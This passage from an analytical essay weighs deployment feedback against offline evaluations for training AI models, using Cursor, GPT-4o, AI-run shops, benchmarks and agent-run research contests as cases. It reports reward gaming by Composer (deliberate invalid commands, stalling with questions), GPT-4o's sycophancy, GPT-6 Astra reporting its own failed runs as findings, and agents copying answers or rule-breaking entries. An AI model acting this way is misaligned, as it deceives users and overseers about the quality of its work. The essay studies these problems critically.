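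For office work, a laboratory can pay people to record their screens, or buy documents from companies. These records would fill much of the gap that Reed describes between writing about a task and doing it. But they show the situations people get into, and a model makes different mistakes. An experienced bookkeeper would rarely delete the whole ledger, so her records won't show a model how to recover from that mistake. To learn this, the model has to make its own attempts, and somebody has to judge them.

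### Verdicts on whether an attempt succeeded

Cursor, which makes a code editor, is the clearest example of a company learning from its customers' decisions. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or ignores it and keeps typing. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trains it on these decisions.

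In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method also needs user reactions to the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor had to release the new version and collect reactions to it, which took an hour and a half to two hours.

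The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. With the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. If they had previously accepted 25 out of every 100 and rejected 75, the rejections would have fallen to about 54. Cursor could have tested in-house whether a suggestion was correct code, but only the programmers knew what they were about to type.

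By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. When Cursor gave different versions to different users, the improved version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but they came after Composer had already been trained in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues wanted real users because users are much harder to simulate than computers.

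Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor was discarding any attempt that contained an invalid command, so when the model was likely to fail at a task, it issued an invalid command on purpose and avoided the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. That is plausible, but Cursor caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring the model. Cursor also runs its own tests on each new version before release, so it still needs laboratory evaluations.

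A later version, Composer 2.5, rivalled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* puts Composer 2.5's average cost at $0.44 a task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. This suggests that a company with many customers and a narrow product can compete with much larger laboratories. These results don't show how much the customers' verdicts contributed, because Composer's other training may explain most of its success.

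### When users reward the wrong thing

OpenAI had a worse experience with users' verdicts. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, praising bad ideas and telling people what they wanted to hear. Users complained and shared examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles. An honest answer lists the risks, while a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. The user rates the answer straight away, months before finding out whether the candles sell. The rating therefore reflects how the answer felt, and a model trained on enough of these ratings will learn to flatter.

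Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and relied on the quantitative results. Wider deployment exposed the fault within days, but OpenAI could have found it earlier with a better test or by taking the expert testers' concerns more seriously.

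The shop had a similar problem. Anthropic suspects that Claude gave away so many discounts because it was trained to be helpful. In the later trial, the company added an AI manager to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. A customer who gets a free tungsten cube will probably be happy with the service, but the shop's owner would judge it differently. Anyone who trains a model on verdicts from deployment therefore has to decide whose verdicts to use.

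### Preferences that exist only once people choose

Reed's claim that some preferences don't exist until people act in a market goes back to a dispute among economists over whether a government could plan an economy without markets.

Ludwig von Mises made the best-known early case against planning in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). One of his examples is the decision whether to build a railway. A railway makes transport cheaper, but it uses iron, coal and labour that could have made other things. In a market economy, a planner can add up the costs and savings in money. If the state owns all the iron and coal, nobody trades them, so they have no prices. The planner then has no common unit for comparing a ton of iron with an hour of a carter's time, and can't tell whether the railway is worth building.

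In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek wrote about knowledge scattered among many people. A shipping agent, for example, may know of a steamer about to sail half-empty. Much of this knowledge never gets into statistics, and some of it is useful only briefly. Prices let people act on it without anyone having to collect it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know about the mine.

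Wang's *2024 letter* applies this idea to tests, and Reed extends it to training data. Reed credits the point to Mises in a note, but his version goes further than Mises's or Hayek's. Mises was concerned with missing prices, and Hayek with things that people already know but a planner doesn't. The economist James Buchanan came closer to Reed's view in 1982, when he argued that people don't know what they will choose until they take part in the market.

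The analogy with planning is weak for tasks whose success doesn't depend on a market. Soviet engineers could tell whether a rocket had reached orbit, even if no one could say whether its metal would have been more useful in tractors. A laboratory can check whether a proof is valid or whether a protein binds to its target. It may need a market to learn which proteins are worth making, but it can train a model to design them without that information.

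AI companies also differ from Mises's planners because they operate in an economy with existing markets. They can look up the price of steel, read customers' reviews and buy sales records. Such information helps less with a product nobody has seen before, but manufacturers have long tested new breakfast cereals on a few hundred people before selling them. An AI company could do the same with a new model, which would be deployment on a very small scale.

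Reed's argument is stronger where other people react to what the model does. If a shop cuts its prices, its neighbour may do the same, and last year's sales records won't show what happens next. A simulation can include competitors. Vending Times reported that in Andon's August 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the other models and soon sold below it. But its competitors were also AI models, and human shopkeepers might have reacted differently.

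### What a company can't learn from its customers

Deployment gives a company access to useful information only if its customers agree to share it, as Reed acknowledges. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic ruled out training on customers' data without their permission. Some customers couldn't easily give permission, because a law firm's files contain its clients' secrets and an office worker's inbox contains messages from people who never agreed to share them. The firms with the rarest records may also be the most reluctant to share them, because those records give them an advantage over competitors.

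Other verdicts arrive too late to improve the model they concern. Cursor usually hears from a user within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect the wait to grow as models take on longer tasks and come back to the user every few hours or less often. Each verdict should then be clearer, because the user can judge a finished piece of work, but there will be fewer of them. In other professions the wait is much longer. A mistake in a ten-year lease may cause no trouble until the tenant leaves, and by then the laboratory will have replaced the model that drafted it many times.

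Real outcomes also depend on many things besides the model. Suppose 60% of a coding model's edits normally stay in users' code, and a new version raises that share by 2.28%, to about 61.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, a company would need to compare about 20,000 edits from each version. Cursor can probably collect that many quickly. A company with AI managers in 50 shops couldn't detect such a small improvement from a year's profits, because the weather, the rent and the competition would affect each shop far more.

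So deployment provides the best feedback when a model does many short tasks and customers react soon afterwards. Programming meets these conditions, but it is also where laboratories already have the best automatic tests. In areas where those tests are worst, such as running a business or giving legal advice, customer feedback also tends to be scarce and slow.

### Substitutes for deployment

A laboratory can be its own customer, at least for programming. After users found an early Cursor model fast but not capable enough for everyday work, the company built a benchmark from its own code and development work. Cursor aimed for a version that its own developers would choose every day, according to the conference AI Engineer. Testing in-house is cheap and quick and requires no outside permission, and it works well because Cursor's developers do much the same work as its customers.

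Employees are less useful as testers when they differ from ordinary customers, as with the tungsten cubes. They also get used to a system. Anthropic's staff eventually tired of trying to trick the office shop, so the company lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. Futurism reports that the newspaper's AI-run kiosk started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon financially ruined. A laboratory may therefore need outsiders to find some faults, although a single newsroom was enough in this case.

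Buying records of real work is a good substitute for deployment when people have already written down most of what matters. It is less useful when the work involves conversation or physical skill, or when the mix of tasks is changing. Companies are also trying to simulate workplaces. Plato, for example, raised $16 million in October 2026 to build simulated jobs for AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

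Hired experts can supply verdicts too. They have time to check an answer properly, and they don't benefit from a flattering one. But they are expensive, while customers give their verdicts for free. If Cursor paid programmers ten cents to judge one in every hundred Tab requests, it would spend about $400,000 a day. The programmers would also have to guess what each user had been about to type. Experts are better value for long, difficult tasks, where each verdict is worth more and customers provide fewer.

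Finally, a laboratory can run a business itself. Andon's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) argues that building safe AI requires "grounding in real-world data", and the company hopes to find problems before they do widespread harm. In 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent based on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon gave Luna $100,000, took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and planned to use what it learned to improve benchmarks.

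Luna approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and posted an employee's salary in a public channel. After four months it had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites the *New York Times*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a report by an SFGate visitor who found that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, which would be a loss of $40,000. The two reports may have counted different costs.

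Either figure is hard to interpret, because new shops often lose money at first and Andon didn't give a human manager the same budget and a similar shop for comparison. Its co-founder Axel Backlund says in *When an AI agent opens a new store* that Luna can do each of the tasks, but that making a profit may need "something more strategic". If he is right, separate tests of ordering, pricing and hiring would not have revealed the problem. But we can't tell from one unprofitable shop what is missing, or whether a new version of the model has it.

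The shop's rent alone will be $270,000 over three years. At the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, that would buy between 135 and 1,350 commissioned training tasks, each of which a model could attempt thousands of times. Running a shop is a very expensive way to give a model practice or judge its performance, though the price may be reasonable for finding out what to put in the tasks. In September 2026 Andon began offering its software to others who want AI to run their organisations, so that they could try many more experiments than Andon could run itself.

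## Whether better evaluations could close the gap

Andon learned what to put in its tests by running a shop, but it could have learned some of this by asking experienced shopkeepers. Reed's critics argue more generally that deployment improves a model only through signal, which is information about whether an attempt succeeded. A reward of 1 changes the weights in the same way whether it comes from a satisfied customer or a grader in the lab, so a lab that can reproduce the customer's verdict doesn't need to deploy the model to get that signal.

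On this view, a good evaluation could be better than deployment. A laboratory can give the same problem to two versions of a model thousands of times, whereas a customer usually needs it solved once. The laboratory can pay an expert to spend an hour on an answer that a customer would only glance at. It can test the model on events that rarely happen in ordinary use. Airlines use simulators to teach pilots to handle engine fires, because a pilot who learned only from real flights might never see one.

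All this depends on somebody being able to build such evaluations. We can judge a design by five criteria:

- validity, or how closely the score follows the ability people care about
- speed, or whether results arrive in time for the researchers' next decision
- cost, both to build the test and to run it on each new model
- resistance to gaming, or how hard it is to raise the score without improving the ability
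- renewal, or whether the test's makers can replace tasks that models have solved or memorised

Many existing benchmarks have poor validity. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Many were meant to measure a vague concept, such as reasoning, but didn't define it clearly, and only about 16% included statistical tests or uncertainty estimates for comparing models. This helps the critics on one point, because if most tests are carelessly made, their failure to predict useful work doesn't show that careful ones would fail too.

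### Paid work judged against professionals

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) turned finished freelance jobs into a test. They bought most of their material from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. Each of the 240 projects consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work, such as an architectural plan or an animated advertisement. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, and the average price was $633.

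An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare that version with the professional's work, and each judges whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides, and the agent's score is the percentage of projects accepted. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall below professional standards.

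The team paid freelancers an average of $41 per sample, so the 550 samples it first collected cost about $23,000, or three months' rent on Andon's shop. Checking and cleaning them took a lot more work. Each judgment takes about 11 minutes, so judging every project three times takes roughly 140 hours, compared with the more than 6,000 hours that the professionals spent. This supports Reed's critics, because a market had already produced the problems and solutions, and nobody had to deploy a model to get them.

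The best score was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. Part of the rise came from a better test setup. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, so a single update more than doubled the score. Outsiders can't tell how much of that increase came from training on similar projects.

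Mazeika and colleagues' index excludes jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. A model that scored 100% might still be a poor tutor or project manager. Reed's argument is also strongest for these kinds of work, because success depends on how other people react.

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), took a similar approach. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. Other experts compared a model's work with a professional's on 220 of the tasks, without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

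Yet at about the same time, no agent scored more than 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests used real work and human judges, so most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval's tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, and the instructions included all the necessary context. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context.

GDPval also takes much longer to grade. Each comparison took over an hour, and the team made nine for each of the 220 tasks, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. OpenAI therefore trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a single expert's verdict is also rather noisy.

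People also disagree about which work to include. OpenAI chose occupations from the largest sectors of the American economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake, because many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. A government worried about unemployment might still prefer OpenAI's choice, since a test's validity depends on the question it is used to answer.

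### Code that a maintainer would merge

METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass programming tests. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build maintainers' judgment into the test. They work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. They recruited more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task, which comes to more than 6,000 hours for the original 150 tasks.

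The maintainers divided their requirements into blockers, which a patch must meet for them to accept it, and less serious ones such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all requirements it meets.

Besides running hidden tests, the graders run the model's own tests on the old, faulty code, where a useful test should fail, and check that the patch hasn't changed unrelated files. If the model names a function differently from the hidden tests, a language model adapts the tests to match, which avoids the fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Another language model judges the quality of the code.

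In one task, a single new function must print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The program behaved correctly, so it would have passed an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there, a flaw the maintainer had classed as a blocker.

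Each task's author also tries to get a wrong patch past the graders, then writes a valid but unusual patch to see whether they reject it. Cognition keeps the tasks private. These are sensible precautions against gaming, though the privacy makes it harder for outsiders to check the benchmark. The review in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* ended with the verdict "Not enough info".

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and more requirements that the instructions don't mention. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough programmer would fix both.

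| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Of the eight models Cognition compared, the top two lost about 10 points and the other six lost at least 19. The older version had almost hidden a large difference in thoroughness. Fable 5.2 later scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic, but Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie* reports 45.6%, possibly because the settings were different.

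Even this benchmark only predicts what maintainers would decide, because maintainers write the requirements in advance and don't review each patch. The predictions may get worse as models write bad code in new ways.

A company can also build a benchmark from its own work. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes one made from 65 code changes that the software company's engineers had already accepted. Scripts automate most of the process of turning changes into tasks, so the company can add new tasks with little effort. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts. But Snowflake grades the agents' patches only with the tests that came with the original changes, so its engineers might still reject some that pass.

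### Rubrics and automatic judges

People are too slow to grade a model throughout its training. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 freelance projects, with eight attempts at each, and repeats this 100 times. Grading all 800,000 attempts at 11 minutes each would take one person more than 70 years of full-time work. Developers therefore ask experts to write a list of grading criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model apply it.

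*New Frontier of AI*, a conference talk by Scale AI, which sells training data, argues that AI progress is increasingly held up by tasks whose results are hard to verify. Scale AI uses rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. It reports that results are better and the reward is harder to exploit when a model adds criteria during training, by comparing good and bad answers, than when the criteria stay fixed.

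A rubric score can still be misleading. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the limit on answer length set so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

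Suppose a piece of work has ten essential requirements, and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only 35% of the time. If the chance of meeting each requirement rises to 99%, it will meet all ten 90% of the time. The average rubric score rises by only nine points, but the share of usable work more than doubles. FrontierCode's blockers address this problem by giving no credit to a patch that fails an essential requirement.

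The judge also has to be competent. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its acceptance rate on four older models matched the human judges' rate of about 3%. The Center then tested the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

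The judge ranked the models in almost the same order as the human verdicts (rank correlation 0.90), so it could help a researcher choose between them. It would be much worse at providing training rewards. Even if it recognised all of GPT-5.5's acceptable work, about 65% of the GPT-5.5 work it accepted would be bad, and training would reinforce whatever had led it to accept the bad work. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. To notice the difference, the judge had to open and inspect the 3D file, and current models are weak at using the software this requires.

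### Simulated worlds

A game's rules determine who wins. In Civilization V, a strategy game, each player develops a country from ancient times and can win through conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. *Vox Deorum* (2025) tested language models that set a country's overall strategy while the game's existing program moved its armies. Across 2,327 complete games, two openly available models were competitive with the existing program and played in noticeably different styles.

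Civilization V is a cheaper and faster test than running a real country. Researchers can run many games at once and generate a new map for each, and a model can't easily win through flattery. Its weakness is validity, because the rules state exactly what every building costs and what counts as winning, whereas in real politics people argue about both.

Games can also become too easy to be useful tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. On the Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, discussed testing models on whichever new video game has just become popular. His colleague Adamczewski doubted that an employer could learn much from the result about how well a model would do routine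 office administration.

A simulation of a real business, such as Vending-Bench, may be a more valid test than a game, but its designer has to know enough about the business. Someone building an accounting simulator could include late invoices and a dishonest supplier, but would probably leave out some problem so routine that no accountant thought to mention it.

### Questions without known answers

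Forecasting tests ask about future events, so a model can't have memorised the answers. A common metric is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

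The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If an event's real probability is *q* and a model states *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Researchers can always find more questions, and grading the answers takes almost no work, but a forecast about next year's election can't be graded until next year. Researchers can get quicker results by asking about events that happened after the model's training data ends, although a model with web access may find the answer. Forecasting is also only part of most jobs, and a model might correctly predict that a shop will fail without knowing how to save it.

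*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) proposes "progress-oriented" benchmarks, on which a better score is itself a scientific advance. Its example is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Between June 2024 and August 2025, participants reduced the time from 45 minutes to just under three. Jin and colleagues then had OpenAI's o3 repeatedly modify the fastest program. After about 900 attempts, o3 had cut the time from 175.2 seconds to 172.7, mainly by storing some numbers less precisely.

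That is an improvement of only 1.4%, but anyone can use it, and similar discoveries from the contest have helped with larger models. To prevent cheating, the test replaces the program's measure of accuracy with its own and stops the program from changing the data. Jin and colleagues admit that this also rules out legitimate improvements to the way the program measures its errors during training.

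Open mathematical problems are the best evidence that AI can make important progress without deployment. The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in May 2026. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In October, an internal Claude model found a surprisingly fast method for a famous logic problem, with no human input according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

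Such problems do well on nearly all five criteria. People want the solution itself, so the result doesn't have to stand in for some other ability. A proof-checking program such as Lean can verify each step quickly and cheaply, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the check, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The main difficulty is renewal, because a solved problem can't be used again and suitable new ones are hard to find.

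These results show that AI progress doesn't always have to wait for customers, but they don't refute Reed's claim about most valuable work, because mathematics has unusually reliable graders and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to it. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also disagree about how isolated the Navier–Stokes work was. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's earlier use of its coding tool couldn't have influenced its model.

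In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners argued that AI companies are optimising the wrong thing, and that using famous problems as benchmarks harms mathematics. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

This is a case of Goodhart's law. A mathematician who solved a famous problem usually had to develop new ideas that others could use elsewhere, so solutions were a good sign of understanding. An AI system might produce a correct proof thousands of steps long that teaches nobody anything. If so, companies could solve many famous problems while mathematicians understood little more than before.

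But people can sometimes extract the ideas afterwards. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the October logic result. Terence Tao published an explanation of an AI-assisted counterexample to another old conjecture. Researchers might also be able to measure understanding by giving two groups of doctoral students different proofs of the same theorem and seeing which group does better on related problems. This would be slower than running Lean and would need many students, but it wouldn't require a company to deploy anything.

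### Tests that change with the models

Any fixed test eventually becomes too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. Lun Wang, an AI researcher, has proposed evaluations that evolve with the models. One way would be to replace tasks whenever most models solve them, and to base new ones on mistakes the best models still make.

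Some testers already do something similar. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions a second version of GDPval, with longer tasks from real projects. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* describes a test in which models write tests for existing software. Scale Labs changed the data after noticing that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had begun looking up the original programmers' work online, which a fixed test would have continued to reward.

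Frequent changes make scores hard to compare over time. Artificial Analysis revised its index, which combines many tests, twice in a week in September 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions, added new tests, and raised the share of secret tests from 20% to 45%. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 before the first revision and by 57 to 55 after it, and the two were tied at 53 after the second. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping some tasks in both versions and running older models on the new one.

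Burnham is confident that people can keep making useful benchmarks. He argues that if someone wants a task done and an AI system still can't do it after half a day of careful attempts, that task could become a benchmark. Better tests cost more, but AI companies' revenues are also growing, and knowing what models can do matters more as they become more powerful. GPQA Diamond came out in late 2023 and stayed useful for about two years, despite the arrival of a new generation of reasoning models. He recommends releasing a small trial version first, so that nobody spends six months building a test that is already too easy.

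He also suggests using existing judges. Google entered its solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad anonymously, and the contest's judges marked them the same way they marked the students'. AI systems could similarly enter short-story competitions or submit papers for peer review. Such tests are valid and are new every year, but they are slow, and editors might object to receiving thousands of machine-written stories.

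Burnham makes a good case that benchmarks will continue to inform people about AI, but it is less clear that they will be good enough to guide its development. A test that saturates on the day of its release still shows how far AI has come, but it can't help a researcher choose between two new models. Benchmarks also vary in quality. Of eight benchmarks that Epoch AI reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

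### Whether scores predict results in use

The best way to settle the dispute would be to check whether scores from offline tests, which are run before release, predict how well a model does with real users. Companies that recommend news, films or hotels have made this comparison for years. In a typical offline test, a researcher hides the last article each reader opened and counts how often the system would have recommended it. In a live trial, the company randomly assigns visitors to different systems and compares how the visitors behave.

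Offline and live tests can disagree badly. Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) tried several recommendation systems on the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch. Recommending the most popular stories was the best method offline and the worst in the live trial. One likely reason is that the offline test used records of what people had read on a site that already promoted popular stories. Readers would have found those stories anyway, so recommending them again added little.

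*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes a similar experience at the travel company Booking.com. For 23 pairs of models, the company compared the improvement in the offline score with the improvement in a business measure during a live trial. The correlation was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27. Choosing between such models by their offline scores alone might have been no better than choosing at random.

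The offline tests may still have been useful for eliminating bad models, even if they were poor at choosing among good ones. Booking.com studied models that were already good enough to deploy, and a correlation shrinks when we look only at the top scorers. Recommendations are also especially hard to test offline, because they change what people see and therefore what they choose. We expect offline tests to work better for code and better still for proofs.

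There is less evidence on language models. Adamczewski said on the podcast that if he had known in 2020 how well AI would do on GPQA, he would have predicted much bigger economic effects than followed. He also thought that GDPval had failed as an early sign of automation. Burnham replied that nobody should have expected it to be one, because its tasks are so self-contained. He cited Florian Brand, who worked on Epoch AI's report about the benchmark and compared its tasks to fixing individual bugs, which AI now does well without having replaced software engineers.

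Epoch AI's tests of its own work give a more direct comparison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general ability, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. But Hong and colleagues had earlier removed a simple chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. In that case, success on the test led to success in use, though the job was small and the test was almost identical to it.

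A more decisive study would take many versions of one model, score each offline, give each to a random group of users, and compare the offline scores with the user results. If a study of 20 versions found a correlation of 0.5, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. With 100 versions and the same correlation, the range would narrow to about 0.3 to 0.6. Laboratories already have offline scores for hundreds of internal versions, but they release very few of those versions. To collect the missing user results, they would have to give some customers models that they expect to be worse.

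## When AI systems do the optimising

AI agents now propose and run some experiments, so laboratories no longer need people to write every version of a model they want to compare. Unlike a human researcher, an agent told to raise a score doesn't have to plan a career or please reviewers, so its behaviour shows what an optimiser does when it has a clear metric and few other incentives.

Most of these agents work in a loop. The agent reads the program that trains a model, changes it, runs it and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else.

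### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy published "autoresearch", a system that runs this loop on a small language model. According to VentureBeat, each experiment usually gets five minutes on one graphics chip. The metric is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so better predictions give a lower score.

In one overnight run the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, an improvement of 2.8%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates to its weights. The agent also found that one group of weights lacked regularisation, which is a standard way to keep weights from growing too large. adlrocha points out in *Auto-research* that skilled researchers had maintained that code for months without fixing this.

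Karpathy then left an agent running for two days. It tried about 700 changes, and about 20 helped. Fortune (2026) reports that the same changes made a larger but still fairly small model train 11% faster. The time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The gains therefore carried over to a bigger model, which would probably not have happened if the agent had only been picking lucky runs. But the two models were closely related. The five-minute limit also rewards changes that suit one chip, so the best setting on one machine may not be the best on another. Halving the batch size gives a model twice as many updates for the same amount of text, which may be especially useful when training stops after five minutes. This is a small case of an optimiser adapting to the test, though not of cheating.

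### The Parameter Golf contest

OpenAI ran a much larger trial in spring 2026, when it invited the public to build the best very small language model. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight powerful chips. Models were again scored on how well they predicted unseen web text. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using coding agents.

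One entrant, Aiden, was an agent built by the company Weco. Jiang (2026) reports in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* that Aiden set seven of the 47 accepted records, while the most successful human set three. Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days. Jiang runs Weco, but OpenAI reproduced every record itself.

Almost all of Aiden's ideas came from people. In one case it took gated attention from a published paper. The technique improved the score from 1.0719 to 1.0680 but made the model too big for the contest. Aiden then made the model fit by storing the weights with less precision, but the score went back to 1.0718. Soon afterwards another participant posted a better way of dividing text into tokens. Aiden combined all three ideas, experimented for about five days and reached 1.0655. A person might well have given up after the second step, when a lot of work had gained almost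 nothing.

Agents in the contest also spread mistakes. When a submission broke the rules and scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied it and kept developing the same invalid approach. OpenAI received hundreds of submissions on some days, too many for its staff to inspect, so it built an AI system to flag suspicious ones for human review.

Many entries were small changes to the current leader, much like the deep learning papers that Koch and Peterson describe. OpenAI also ran a separate track in which it cared less about the score and more about whether an approach was interesting. There, agents made it easy to try speculative ideas that people might have considered too much work. Entries to this track were more varied, even though participants used the same tools.

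A record in this contest shows only that a technique helps a tiny model predict web text. Jiang gives an example of badly misleading scores from Weco's other work. The company had an agent improve how data was prepared for fraud detection, and the scores looked excellent. But the same code handled the training data and the test data, and information from the test had leaked into training. Weco counted 13 such leaks, and found none after the engineers rewrote the code so that test data couldn't reach training.

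### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open research problem. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the question is how much of the stronger model's ability the teaching can bring out. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

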